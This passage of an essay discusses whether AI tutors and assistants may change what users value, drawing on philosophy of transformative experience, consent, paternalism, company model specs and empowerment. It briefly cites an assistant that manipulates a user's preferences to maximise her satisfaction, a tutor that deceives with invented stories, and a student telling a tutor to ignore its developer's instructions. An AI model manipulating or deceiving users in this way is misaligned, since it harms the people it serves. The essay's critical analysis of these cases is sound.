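An assistant often can't tell which kind of request it has received, but a delay can help. Alice's rule might let her cancel it at any time, with the cancellation taking effect two days later. A craving on Friday will usually have passed by Sunday, but a considered change of mind will usually last. The delay does little harm, because Alice can still walk to the restaurant. A delay would be dangerous if she had committed to keep taking a medicine that had started to make her ill, so she should be able to end that kind of commitment at once.

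Under the commitment, the assistant may refuse, because Alice agreed to that, but it may not tell her that the restaurant has closed.

People who might benefit from a commitment don't always want one. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger studied two grocery delivery programmes in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020) and found that people's immediate choices often differed from the ones they had made in advance. About half accepted an offer to bind themselves to their advance choices, but people whose choices changed more were less likely to accept. A developer who imposed the commitment on those who declined might help some who are unaware that they have a problem, but might also overrule others who trust the choices they make when the food is in front of them.

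Commitments are harder to defend when the later self has different values, not just a craving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals, and tells his wife that if it does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If he later thinks hard about politics and changes his mind, she can honour his earlier request only by overruling him. Families face a similar choice when a relative with dementia wants something that an earlier directive rules out. If Alice had spent a year coming to think that meals with friends matter more to her than living longer, her old instruction would have lost most of its force.

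### Outcomes that a person has to live through

Alice can make her commitment sensibly because she has experienced both healthy and unhealthy eating. Maya has never enjoyed mathematics, so she can't compare her present life with one in which she enjoys it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people face many choices like Maya's, including some of the most important ones.

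A transformative experience, as Paul defines it, teaches a person what something is like, which she could learn only by living through it, and also changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Tasting a durian is a smaller case that changes only what a person knows. Other people can warn you that the fruit smells of dead rats, but you can't learn from their reports how you will value the taste, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains.

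Paul's argument begins with the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person compares options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The value of being a parent depends partly on what it is like. If a person can't know that before becoming a parent, she can't assign the value or do the calculation. Even if someone gave her a value, it would reflect either her present preferences, which parenthood may replace, or future ones that she doesn't yet have.

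Several philosophers reply that people can find out enough to choose well. Elizabeth Harman points to experiences such as caring for a much younger sibling. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. Paul accepts that such statistics can support a choice, but she thinks the choice would not be authentic, because the person would be relying on other people's valuations to decide who she will be.

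A tutor's developer may have the statistics these replies depend on, since thousands of students may have used the tutor before Maya. But she needs figures for students like her. Sarah Moss illustrates the problem with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers describe giving birth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't expect a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. Similarly, 60% of students might enjoy maths after a year with the tutor, but only 20% of those who disliked exercises at the start.

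Paul's argument seems strongest for someone who has been deaf from birth and is considering an implant, because nothing in her life resembles hearing. It is weaker for Maya. She knows what it is like to become absorbed in history and has probably enjoyed solving a puzzle or two, so she can make a rough guess, though it may be a poor one.

### What a student can agree to

Education can still change people in ways they could not have pictured. In *Transformative Education*, Paul and Quiggin (2020) argue that a successful university education does this. As students learn to think critically, they replace some of their concepts and discover new intellectual frameworks, and a deep enough change in understanding changes the person. Paul and Quiggin also describe "awareness of unawareness", which means knowing that your picture of the possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing.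 Maya could have this awareness about mathematics in September.

Most of Maya's lessons will do nothing so dramatic. In *Education as Transformation*, Yacek and Ijaz (2020) criticise theories that use the word "transformative" too freely. Andrea English, for example, applies it both to a student's discovery of why she got a maths problem wrong and to the critic Edward Said's realisation that he had misunderstood the point of his education. Yacek and Ijaz think these experiences are too different to share a name. A tutor that corrects Maya's algebra therefore raises no special problem of consent, though one that tries to make her love mathematics does.

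Santa Clara University's *Transformative Experiences Redefining the Challenge of Informed Consent in Modern Medicine* describes the usual model of medical consent, in which a patient must understand what changes a treatment involves and appreciate how they would apply to her. A person can read about blindness or wear a blindfold and still not appreciate what it would be like for her to be blind. Similarly, Maya can understand how many hours the tutor will ask for, what methods it will use, how earlier students turned out and how she can stop, but she can't fully appreciate what it would be like to care about proofs. So she can consent to the process and to an uncertain result, but her consent doesn't show that the result would be good for her.

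In *Revisiting The Transformative Classroom*, Yacek (2022) argues that the ethical risks of the best-known approaches to transformative education generally outweigh their rewards. He counts consent among the most pressing of these risks, because a student who comes to class has not thereby agreed to the deep psychological change the teacher is aiming for.

A tutor can ask for consent in small steps. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people approach big decisions through smaller, reversible ones, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The tutor could offer Maya one evening of puzzles, then a week of them, and ask each time whether she wants to continue.

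Small steps can also make it hard to see where a path leads. The Stanford entry describes love as a series of small steps, such as a smile, a coffee and then a dinner. No single step transforms anyone, but decades later the couple's lives are unrecognisable. A recommender could turn someone into a conspiracy theorist in the same way, through a series of videos they were happy to watch. To guard against this, the tutor would have to tell Maya where the path usually leads as well as what comes next, and ask her now and then if she likes the direction.

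### A value the learner only partly grasps

Paul's own answer to her problem is that a person can choose a transformative experience because she wants to discover what her life will be like and who she will become. Agnes Callard objects in *Aspiration* (2018) that this gives no way to prefer one discovery to another. Maya would discover something by devoting herself to maths, but also by devoting herself to history.

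Callard argues that people can act rationally on a value they only partly grasp. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur doesn't yet know what to notice when she takes a sip. Her vague sense that there is something worth appreciating gives her a provisional reason to keep tasting, which Callard calls a proleptic reason. She expects to understand this reason better as she goes on, and she can help shape the person she becomes.

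Yacek builds on Callard and divides aspiration into four parts. Maya would have to glimpse the value of mathematics, recognise that she is some distance from it, accept that she must change to embrace it, and resolve to do so. He contrasts this with ambition, in which a person already knows what they want, such as money, status or, in Maya's case, a pass in her exam.

An aspiring student gives a preference-based tutor a present request to act on, even if it is vague. If Maya said that she had seen a friend get excited about a proof and would like to understand why, the tutor could reasonably show her proofs she hadn't asked for and encourage her through the dull parts. But she couldn't check whether the tutor's idea of a beautiful proof was a good one. Yacek says that aspiration has to aim at something really valuable, so a student who longs to humiliate her classmates isn't aspiring at all.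 A developer who used his concept would have to judge which aims are valuable before knowing which requests to encourage.

Callard's account helps less if Maya has no such glimpse. Yacek thinks teachers can provide one, and recalls a physics teacher who teased his class for texting when they could have been noticing how the world works. Johan Dahlbeck, one of the critics Yacek answers, recalls a teacher who handed him an old novel with a cryptic inscription. Dahlbeck took years to open the book, but later saw the gift as an invitation into intellectual life. He suspects that people can recognise such moments only in hindsight and that teachers can't plan them. Yacek replies that some of his own teachers did plan them.

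Alasdair MacIntyre described a more direct method in *After Virtue* (1981). An adult wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but likes sweets. The adult offers sweets for playing once a week and more sweets for winning, and plays so that the child can win with effort. At first the child has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes the child will in time come to care about things that only chess and similar games can offer, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. A child who cared about these things would harm only themselves by cheating.

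A child who plays chess for sweets has agreed to play, but not to become someone who loves chess. Still, the method is fairly open, since the child knows about the bribe and can stop playing. The adult offering the sweets can also stop them to test whether the child's new interest in chess is real.

But such rewards can backfire. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some nursery-school children an award for drawing. In free play a week or two later, those children spent about half as much time drawing as children who had received no award. All of them had liked drawing beforehand, so the result doesn't show that sweets would put off a child with no interest in chess. It does give a developer reason to check what students do after the points and badges stop, especially students who already liked the subject.

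### Approval after the change

A child who comes to love chess will probably be glad that someone taught them. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin proposed that parents may restrict a child partly because of what the child will come to welcome, which he called future-oriented consent. Under this proposal, the tutor could push Maya into exercises in September if she would thank it in June. Her thanks would be retrospective approval, which is a person's approval of a change in themselves after it has happened.

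John Rawls gave a reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) not to rely on later approval alone. He imagined two people of different faiths and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view against their will. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards, but Rawls thought it would still be impermissible to convert them.

Carroll and colleagues tell a second version of Alice's story that raises the same difficulty. Her assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, she eats badly without guilt, and she ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified, but this outcome counts as a success under the final-reward objective.

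A short calculation shows how much approval is worth as evidence. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a course of teaching was good or bad, where "good" means honest and beneficial by some standard other than students' approval. If 90% of students approve after good teaching and 85% after bad, the probability that the teaching was good, given that Maya approves of it, is

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.51.

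Her approval has told the developer almost nothing. The result depends on how often bad teaching wins approval:

| Approval after bad teaching | Chance the teaching was good if Maya approves | Chance if she disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 95% | 49% | 67% |

If bad teaching wins approval only 30% of the time, Maya's approval raises the chance that the teaching was good to 75%. If bad teaching wins approval more often than good teaching does, as skilled flattery might, her approval is slight evidence that the teaching was bad. If bad teaching wins approval 85% of the time, a complaint from Maya is more informative than her approval, so a developer should pay particular attention to the students who object.

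Asking more students helps, but slowly. Suppose 90 out of 100 approve, their answers are independent, and bad teaching has an 85% approval rate. The chance that the teaching was good rises to about 75%, the same as after one student's approval in the top row. The developer would also have to know the approval rates, which requires sorting earlier courses into good and bad by some measure other than approval.

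### Making approval more informative

Telling students about the methods used to teach them can help separate good teaching from bad. Suppose the tutor frightened Maya into studying with invented stories about students who failed. She may be pleased with her new habits until she learns that the stories were false. Suppose also that disclosure reduced approval of bad teaching from 85% to 30% and left approval of good teaching at 90%. If good and bad teaching were equally likely to begin with, the probability that Maya was taught well, given that she approves, would rise from 51% to 75%. But disclosure works only if the teaching doesn't also lead students to approve of the methods. Members of a strict sect may know that its leaders cut them off from their friends and still think the leaders were right.

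The developer should also ask separately about the result and the method. Maya could be delighted that she likes maths and still resent the stories. Being glad of a result also doesn't show that the decision was right, as Harman argued in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). A teenager who has a baby may later be glad she did because she loves the child, even if it was the wrong choice.

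Approval also means more when students could have left. A student is free to leave if she knows she can, faces no penalty and has another way to learn the subject. But the developer must then count those who leave. If 100 students start, 40 leave and 54 of the remaining 60 approve, approval is 90% among those who stayed. If all those who left would disapprove, it is 54% among everyone who started.

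It would also help to wait some months after the student stops using the tutor before asking for their approval, and to have someone other than the tutor ask. By then, gratitude that depended on a friendly chatbot's daily praise might have faded. These precautions make students less likely to approve of bad teaching, but the developer can't use them to determine what counts as bad teaching.

### Better off as judged by which self?

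In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that when public policy nudges people, it should leave them better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme but lets them opt out. A tutor could nudge Maya by showing the hint first and putting the solution one click further away.

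Robert Sugden has questioned whether people make the judgements that this standard needs. In *Do People Really Want to Be Nudged towards Healthy Lifestyles?* (2017), he challenges the assumption that people who eat unhealthy food regard their own choices as mistakes. With Infante and Lecouteux, he also argued in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that correcting errors of reasoning may not reveal a stable preference. Someone with perfect attention and self-control might still want whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria puts in front. Neither choice has to be an error, so there may be no fact about which one she really prefers.

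Sunstein's reply, in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018), draws distinctions that fit tutors quite well. Some people have clear preferences beforehand, and the nudge helps satisfy them, as information would if Maya had a mistaken belief about how to study. Others lack self-control, which resembles the case of unwelcome effort. In the remaining cases, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Sunstein accepts that the "as judged by themselves" standard then gives no unique answer without further work. Teaching someone a new value is one of these cases, so he and his critic nearly agree about it.

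Richard Pettigrew makes a related objection to relying on a person's future self to judge a choice that may transform her. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he instead proposes a weighted combination of the preferences of her past, present and future selves, which also accounts for how likely each future set of preferences is.

Suppose Maya is considering a year of Saturday maths classes. Staying at home counts as zero for every version of her. The present Maya scores the classes at −4. She has a 60% chance of becoming someone who scores them at +10 and a 40% chance of becoming someone who scores them at −6, so her future selves' average is

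0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6.

If her past selves get no weight, the classes come out ahead when her future selves get more than about 53% of the total.

That threshold depends on the scales used for the different Mayas. Doubling every score the future Mayas give would lower it to about 36%. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales of different selves, but whether any such comparison succeeds is still an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. That objection seems less worrying for a tutor, which is already deciding about someone else.

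The method also leaves open who should set the weights. If Maya sets them in September, her September preferences still govern the decision indirectly. R. A. Briggs suggests giving priority to the preferences a person actually comes to have over those she would have had in other circumstances. But when the tutor's choice determines which preferences she comes to have, this rule lets the tutor choose the preferences by which it will be judged.

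### Children and adults

Alice and Charlie are adults, so a developer can reasonably require their agreement before a system tries to change what they value. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a duty not to interfere with others' autonomous choices to undergo transformative experiences. If an adult decides to leave accountancy for the priesthood, a life coach that quietly steered him back for his own good would violate that duty. Dworkin accepted some paternalism towards adults too, and compared it to insurance. People might agree in advance to limited restrictions that protect them from their own serious or irreversible mistakes. Alice's rule is a private version of this insurance, on terms she chose herself.

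Young children can't give this kind of agreement, yet someone has to choose for them. A family that never plays music to its daughter also shapes her. The Stanford entry discusses parents deciding whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, ideally before the age of three. A child who grows up hearing and a child who grows up in a deaf community may each be glad of the life they have, and neither can easily judge the other's life. If the child would approve either way, the parents can't use predicted approval to decide, so they need another standard, such as keeping the child's future open.

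At sixteen, Maya is between these cases. She can understand a plain description of what the tutor will do and say whether she objects. Her school may still require her to learn algebra, but that doesn't give it permission to have a tutor secretly try to change what she loves. If the school wants its students to enjoy mathematics, it can tell them so. It should take a sixteen-year-old's refusal more seriously than a seven-year-old's.

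Later approval is also weaker evidence from pupils than from adults. Most children can't leave school, and few have tried another way of learning the subject, so they have little to compare their teaching with. They may also still be changing when someone asks whether they approve. The Stanford entry puts most people's last period of radical change in their early twenties, so Maya could be grateful at seventeen and feel differently at twenty-five.

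## Goals taken from the teacher's role or from the learner's future options

A developer who can't rely on Maya's present wishes or her later gratitude needs another aim for her tutor. Philosophers and AI researchers have mainly proposed two. The tutor could act as a good teacher would, regardless of what Maya wants, or it could preserve as many of her future options as possible.

### From preferences to standards

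Tan and colleagues argue for basing an AI system's goals on its role. They point out that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons people usually have, which draw on richer ideas such as honesty, beauty or health. They therefore model a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each value she cares about, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then chooses. A finished solution would give Maya more free time tonight than a hint would, but leave her less ready for June. If she can't weigh free time against readiness, she will still click on something, and a reward model will treat the click as a settled preference.

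Maya's reasons for her choice also affect what she will want next. If she took the solution only because she had a history essay to finish, she may well prefer a hint on Saturday, when nothing is due. A tutor that recorded only her choice would offer her a solution again.

Companies that use RLHF usually ask the people they hire which of two replies is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would like to receive. Tan and colleagues call the answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. A judge at a dog show makes the same sort of judgement when she picks the best poodle without wanting to own one. On this account, developers already train models to meet standards, and the comparisons are only evidence of what those standards require.

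Tan and colleagues conclude that a system serving one person should meet the standards that suit its role. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant would admit that it is unsure what the person wants and leave hard choices to her. It would put her values ahead of her immediate requests, let those values develop without manipulating them, and respect other people.

Judging a reply well depends on naming the AI system's role correctly. A complete and correct solution is an excellent reply to Maya from a helpful assistant, and most people comparing replies would probably say so, but it may be a poor reply from a tutor. Ordinary RLHF may therefore teach the model a standard that is wrong for her. Even when the role is named correctly, someone still has to work out what a good tutor does.

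### One request for a solution

Suppose Maya asks the tutor for the full solution to question 6. Under role norms, the tutor must first decide whether its job is to teach her, which it is if her school provided it for maths homework.

A teacher would then ask what Maya has tried. If she hasn't started, a good teacher might give her a first step or work through a similar problem, but wouldn't simply hand over the solution. If she has been stuck for an hour, the best way to teach her may be to show her the full solution and then ask a new question. In either case, the tutor must not pretend that it can't solve the problem.

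Within those limits, the tutor follows Maya's preferences. She can choose between a hint and a worked example, ask for plainer wording, or stop for the night. If she explains that her history essay is due tomorrow, the tutor could show her the solution and record that she still needs to practise this kind of question. Maya then decides how to balance history and maths, and the record keeps anyone from taking the finished homework as evidence that she has learned the maths.

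The norms of the teacher's role give firmer guidance in some cases than in others. Most teachers would expect a student to attempt an exercise before seeing the answer, even if the student doesn't want to make the effort. If Maya wrongly believes that reading solutions is enough, correcting her is part of the job. Whether a teacher should get her to love mathematics is more controversial. Many teachers would want to show her why a proof is elegant, but probably fewer would say they had failed if she understood it and still preferred history.

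### Who writes the norms

Nobody has agreed to these norms yet, however plausible they sound. Tan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards. They draw on contractualism, a family of views in moral philosophy that includes T. M. Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. In *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, Shen (2025) suggests that developers involve educators, students and parents from the start, that professional associations and education ministries publish standards, and that schools or governments could require independent audits before adopting a product.

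Such a group will disagree about Maya. She wants a pass, her parents want a top grade, and her school wants her to enjoy maths. Her teacher wants homework that shows who needs help, the state tests algebra, and the developer wants the school to renew its contract. A vote could produce a bad result. Tan and colleagues give the example of harmful content, where most raters may miss insults aimed at a minority. They suggest giving the people most affected more weight or, in some cases, a veto. In a maths class, those people are the students, who have the most at stake in the exam but also most want to avoid the exercises.

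Asking what each person could reasonably reject is more useful. Maya may dislike having to attempt a problem before seeing the solution, but the attempt takes a few minutes and she still gets the solution. She would have a much better objection if the tutor emailed her parents whenever she asked for an answer, because that would penalize her for seeking help. Her teacher could object if any student could switch off the attempt requirement, since the teacher could no longer tell from the homework what the class understood.

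The parties could also divide the decisions among themselves. The state already decides what every pupil must study, and the teacher knows best whether this week's exercises are for practice or assessment. Maya should decide how high to aim and how many evenings to spend studying. Her parents have a say while she is a minor, for instance over what data the tutor keeps. The developer has never met her and is badly placed to make these decisions, but it controls the model, so it has to make sure that the tutor won't deceive her, no matter who asks it to.

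Negotiating over every product would be slow. Tan and colleagues also accept norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But then the developer has to predict the agreement, which is about as hard as predicting Maya's informed preferences.

### What the companies have written

The companies that train the underlying models have also written their own norms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Fortune (2026) covered as a new document in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a person's immediate desires against her final goals, autonomy and long-term flourishing. The company accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, a programmer who wants a working script may not want to learn to write it herself. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her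 own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

This standard is still mostly based on preferences, with reflection taking the place of better information. It works well if Maya plans on Sunday to practise and then gives in on Thursday, because she would not endorse the shortcut on reflection. It helps less if she has thought about it and doesn't care for maths. Claude might infer that dependence is bad for her anyway, but Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism and imposing its own idea of what is good for people.

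Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be over 18. Maya is sixteen, so she would normally reach Claude through an operator, a company that builds a product on the model. Operators may restrict Claude's default behavior, so her tutor's developer could tell Claude not to give finished solutions. Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces Claude's instructions for a learning project in a calculus course. Under these instructions, Claude should act as a tutor when a student wants help with concepts or problems, help directly when she asks for study materials or summaries, and ask her when it isn't clear which she needs. Maya's request would fall under tutoring even if she wanted the answer.

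OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more weight on who gives an instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a small set of hard rules always applies, while developers and users can change a larger set of defaults. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher authority, so a developer's instruction outranks a user's. OpenAI's first draft in 2024 gave the example of a tutor that a developer has set up to give ninth-grade maths students hints but not complete answers. If a student tells the tutor to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints.

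OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". That would rule out a tutor that keeps Maya chatting for the company's sake, but it doesn't settle whether a quick solution benefits her. The company also doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

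OpenAI's 2024 draft went further and listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. OpenAI presumably meant opinions rather than algebra, but a tutor that corrects Maya's belief about memorising is also changing her mind. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers "have different developmental needs than adults". So for someone of Maya's age, OpenAI already relies on a standard other than what she asks for.

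Google comes closest to writing norms for a teacher. It lists five principles, drawn from research on learning, for its tutoring model, LearnLM. The model should encourage active learning, avoid overloading the student, adapt to her, stimulate her curiosity, and help her track her own progress. Claude and ChatGPT start from what Maya asks for and depart from it when there is reason to, whereas Google's principles for LearnLM assume that she is there to learn. The curiosity principle goes further, since it applies even if she would rather not become curious.

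These texts describe intentions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their models don't always behave as written.

### Positions that nobody chose

A tutor would still favour some teaching practices if nobody wrote the norms down. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) measured which practices GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, favours without instructions on how to teach.

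He first drew up 48 principles at a workshop with the help of ten experts. A panel of 23 people then rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 9. A principle had consensus if at least 70% of the panel gave it an 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. Twenty-nine principles reached consensus, including all seven about how people learn, such as letting students build their own understanding and treating errors as chances to learn. None of the four principles about emotional and aesthetic experience reached consensus.

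Autenrieth then wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that broke it. In one scenario, an AI shows a student several examples and asks what she notices. In another, it explains the rule completely before giving her exercises. GPT-5.1 chose between every pair of the 144 scenarios ten times, with the order swapped half the time, for a total of 102,960 choices.

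GPT-5.1's choices were very consistent. A model that assigned each scenario an estimated utility correctly predicted 92.79% of the pairwise choices. In 10,000 random sets of three scenarios, GPT-5.1's preferences were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) only 22 times, whereas random choices would have produced about 2,500 circular sets. GPT-5.1 strongly favoured asking students to spot patterns, in line with the experts' consensus.

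The scenarios about emotional experience won 60% of their comparisons, more than those in any other area, but the experts disagreed about how AI should be involved in emotional support. Of the 17 who answered a follow-up question on this, one wanted AI to provide the support directly, eight wanted it to recognise stress and refer the student to a person, and eight thought both approaches mattered, depending on the context.

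That 60% is hard to interpret because each area's figure averages over scenarios that follow its principles and scenarios that break them. If GPT-5.1 strongly favored good emotional support and strongly disfavored bad emotional support, the area would still score near 50%. A high average could mean that the model gives weight to emotions, or just that the bad examples in this area were mild. Autenrieth also reports a strong preference for moments of insight and absorption in a task, so his reading may still be right.

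He also emphasises that the model and the experts diverged exactly where the experts disagreed among themselves. But that is almost bound to happen, because any definite position conflicts with half of an evenly split panel. GPT-5.1 also had to answer "A" or "B", while the experts could say that both approaches had their place. The model could still show indifference by choosing each option half the time, which it did for about 10% of pairs.

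The study is good evidence that GPT-5.1 has stable leanings about teaching, but weaker evidence of what those leanings are. It tested one model, in German, by having it choose between descriptions. A model could favour "What do you notice?" in a survey and still give Maya the solution when she insists. Autenrieth can't tell whether the leanings came from human raters, the text the model learned from, or something else. Whatever their source, a tutor would have norms for teaching even if its developer wrote none.

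### Whether role norms are only other people's preferences

People can at least dispute norms that are written down. A critic could still object that such norms only replace Maya's preferences with someone else's, as Autenrieth's panel illustrates. He asked the experts to rank four profiles for an AI system in education. None ranked the achievement-oriented profile first, and 81.8% ranked it last. But Maya is using a tutor to pass an exam. A tutor designed to suit the panel might help her pass, if attention to the process of learning also produces results, but her passing would be a side effect of pursuing the experts' aim.

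A defender of role norms can reply that a norm has to meet conditions that a preference doesn't. Its supporters must be able to justify it to the students it affects, apply it to all of them equally, and follow it even when it is inconvenient. For example, a teacher may enjoy a quiet classroom, but she can't call a tutor good on the grounds that it keeps her students silent.

The two views give different answers if everyone wants the wrong thing. Suppose Maya, her parents, her school and the developer would all be content for students to memorise solutions in May and forget them by July. A tutor that arranged this would go against none of their preferences, yet many teachers would call it bad teaching. A defender of preferences might answer that the complaint rests on what Maya would want at thirty. The defender could also accept role norms as a practical way to satisfy people's preferences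 in the long run. Tan and colleagues allow that someone might justify norms by their consequences, but prefer to rely on fair agreement because people are unlikely ever to share one scale for ranking outcomes.

Agreement among adults does little to protect a child, because she has little part in it. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a limit on what parents, schools and states may do to her, even when they all agree.

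### A child's open future

Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that children have "rights-in-trust", which others must protect for the adults they will become. A young child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can take the choice away before she is old enough to make it. Feinberg discussed Amish parents in Wisconsin who wanted to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The US Supreme Court sided with the parents in 1972. Feinberg thought an education should equip a child to choose among many kinds of life, including ones her parents would never choose for her.

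Maya's future options give the school a reason to teach her algebra that doesn't depend on her liking it. If she fails maths at sixteen, engineering, medicine and many apprenticeships may be closed to her at twenty. But this argument supports teaching her the skill, not trying to make her like it. She needs to be able to factorise a quadratic for an engineering course, and she can decide later whether she enjoys it.

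In *The Demands of Liberal Education* (1999), Meira Levinson argues that a liberal state should go beyond keeping children's options open and help them become autonomous, which involves being able to form, examine and revise their own idea of a good life. A child could have many careers open to her without being in the habit of asking which would be worth having. In her view, schools should therefore give children some distance from their families' commitments and acquaint them with other ways of living.

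A tutor built on Levinson's idea would explain why it sets exercises and let Maya plan more of her own revision as the exam approached. It could also show her maths at its best, to give her something to judge. The school would then succeed if she could make an informed choice about maths, even if she chose history.

Autonomy is a contested value too. William Galston argued in *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995) that a liberal state should protect a diversity of ways of life, and some of these don't prize self-examination. Parents from such a community might reasonably see a tutor as an opponent if it encourages their daughter to question everything. Levinson's position requires the state to take a side. Taking a side seems easier to defend for a maths tutor than for one that teaches religion or politics.

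### Empowerment

Researchers in artificial life and robotics have a formula for part of this idea. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how far a person's actions can affect where she ends up. In a state s, it is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here A is the sequence of actions she takes over the next n steps, and S′ is the state she reaches. The term I is the mutual information between them, or how many bits of information knowing A gives about S′. It depends on p(a), the probability that she picks each sequence, and the formula uses the p(a) that makes it largest. Empowerment therefore depends on what she could do, not on what she wants. If chance plays no part, empowerment equals log₂ of the number of different states she can reach.

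Suppose a test has ten questions and Maya can answer two of them. She can answer or skip each of those two and has to leave the rest blank, so she can hand in four different papers, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If she learns to answer four more questions, she can hand in 64 different papers and has 6 bits.

Chance reduces the figure. Suppose Maya will study either engineering or history, and engineering requires a pass in maths. If she aims for history, she gets it. If she aims for engineering, she gets it with probability p, her chance of passing, and otherwise has to study history. Her empowerment is then

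log₂(1 + p(1 − p)^((1 − p)/p)).

Memorising solutions gives the student a 0.4 chance of passing and 0.25 bits of empowerment, while practice gives her a 0.8 chance and 0.62 bits. A certain pass would give her 1 bit. A tutor that maximised empowerment would therefore have her practise, without finding out whether she wanted to be an engineer.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues used empowerment to design helpers in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). A helper that guesses someone's goal can get in the way if it guesses wrong, while one that increases the person's control is useful for many goals. Empowerment is hard to calculate when movement is continuous, so their program instead simulates many random sequences of actions and measures how widely the end states are spread. They tested the method with people playing *Lunar Lander*, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used.

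Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their coding assistant learns from existing text to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

That design suits a programmer who has written the routine parts many times, but the routine parts are often what Maya needs to learn. If a tutor filled in every predictable line of algebra and left her only the choice of method, she would miss the practice she needs. The same tutor might suit a university student who mastered algebra years ago.

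### What a count of options leaves out

The coding assistant increases what people can do while they have it, but Maya will sit her exam without her tutor. If the tutor answers any question she asks, she can hand in any of 1,024 different papers at home, so her empowerment is 10 bits. A tutor that maximised this figure would give her solutions. The developer therefore has to calculate her empowerment as if the tutor were gone. In this example, it then rises with every question she learns to answer alone, much as a learning gain does.

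Maya's beliefs don't appear in the formula either. She could have a reliable route to engineering and never take it because she wrongly thinks engineers have to be born good at maths. Her empowerment would be the same if she didn't believe this. Levinson's autonomous student would be able to question that belief, so empowerment captures only part of what Levinson means by autonomy.

The formula also leaves out the value of the options. Giving Maya a choice of sixteen ink colours for her test paper would add 4 bits, as much as teaching her to answer four more questions. A designer can fix this by listing which outcomes count as different, but that requires a judgement about what matters in a life. The judgement is modest, since the designer has to rank engineering and history above ink colour but doesn't have to rank one subject above the other.

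Adults sometimes want fewer options. Alice asked her health assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, and an assistant that maximised her options over the next week wouldn't agree to do so. Its developer might have it consider a longer period, because serious illness would take away far more options than going without fast food. But Alice might also want to marry or move abroad for good, and people don't usually do either to increase their options. Feinberg's argument doesn't rule out such choices for Alice, since he argues for protecting a child's choices only until the child can make them.

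No one can keep every option open for a child. Suppose Maya has 600 hours for serious study before university, and reaching the standard for a conservatoire or for a selective maths degree takes 500 hours each. If she divides her time equally to keep both possible, she will qualify for neither. Claudia Mills's *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003) questions whether parents can or should try to keep all of a child's options open. A childhood spent sampling everything is itself a particular way to live, and it leaves out what a child can get only from long commitment.

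A more defensible aim is to keep enough good options open, which justifies some lessons much better than others. Basic algebra is useful to a great many people and takes a limited number of hours to learn. Raising Maya from a safe pass to a top grade might open a few more courses, but it would take time away from studying history. Keeping her options open is therefore a strong reason for the tutor to get her to a pass, but only a weak reason to push her further.

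Feinberg also saw that the argument risks being circular. We want to leave the adult Maya free to choose the life that suits her, but what suits her will depend partly on how adults raised her. He answered that a child has leanings of her own from early on, and that her parents should start from those and give her a growing share in the decisions. Maya is sixteen, so her share should be large, and she has already shown that she would rather study history.

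## Limits on how a system may change a person

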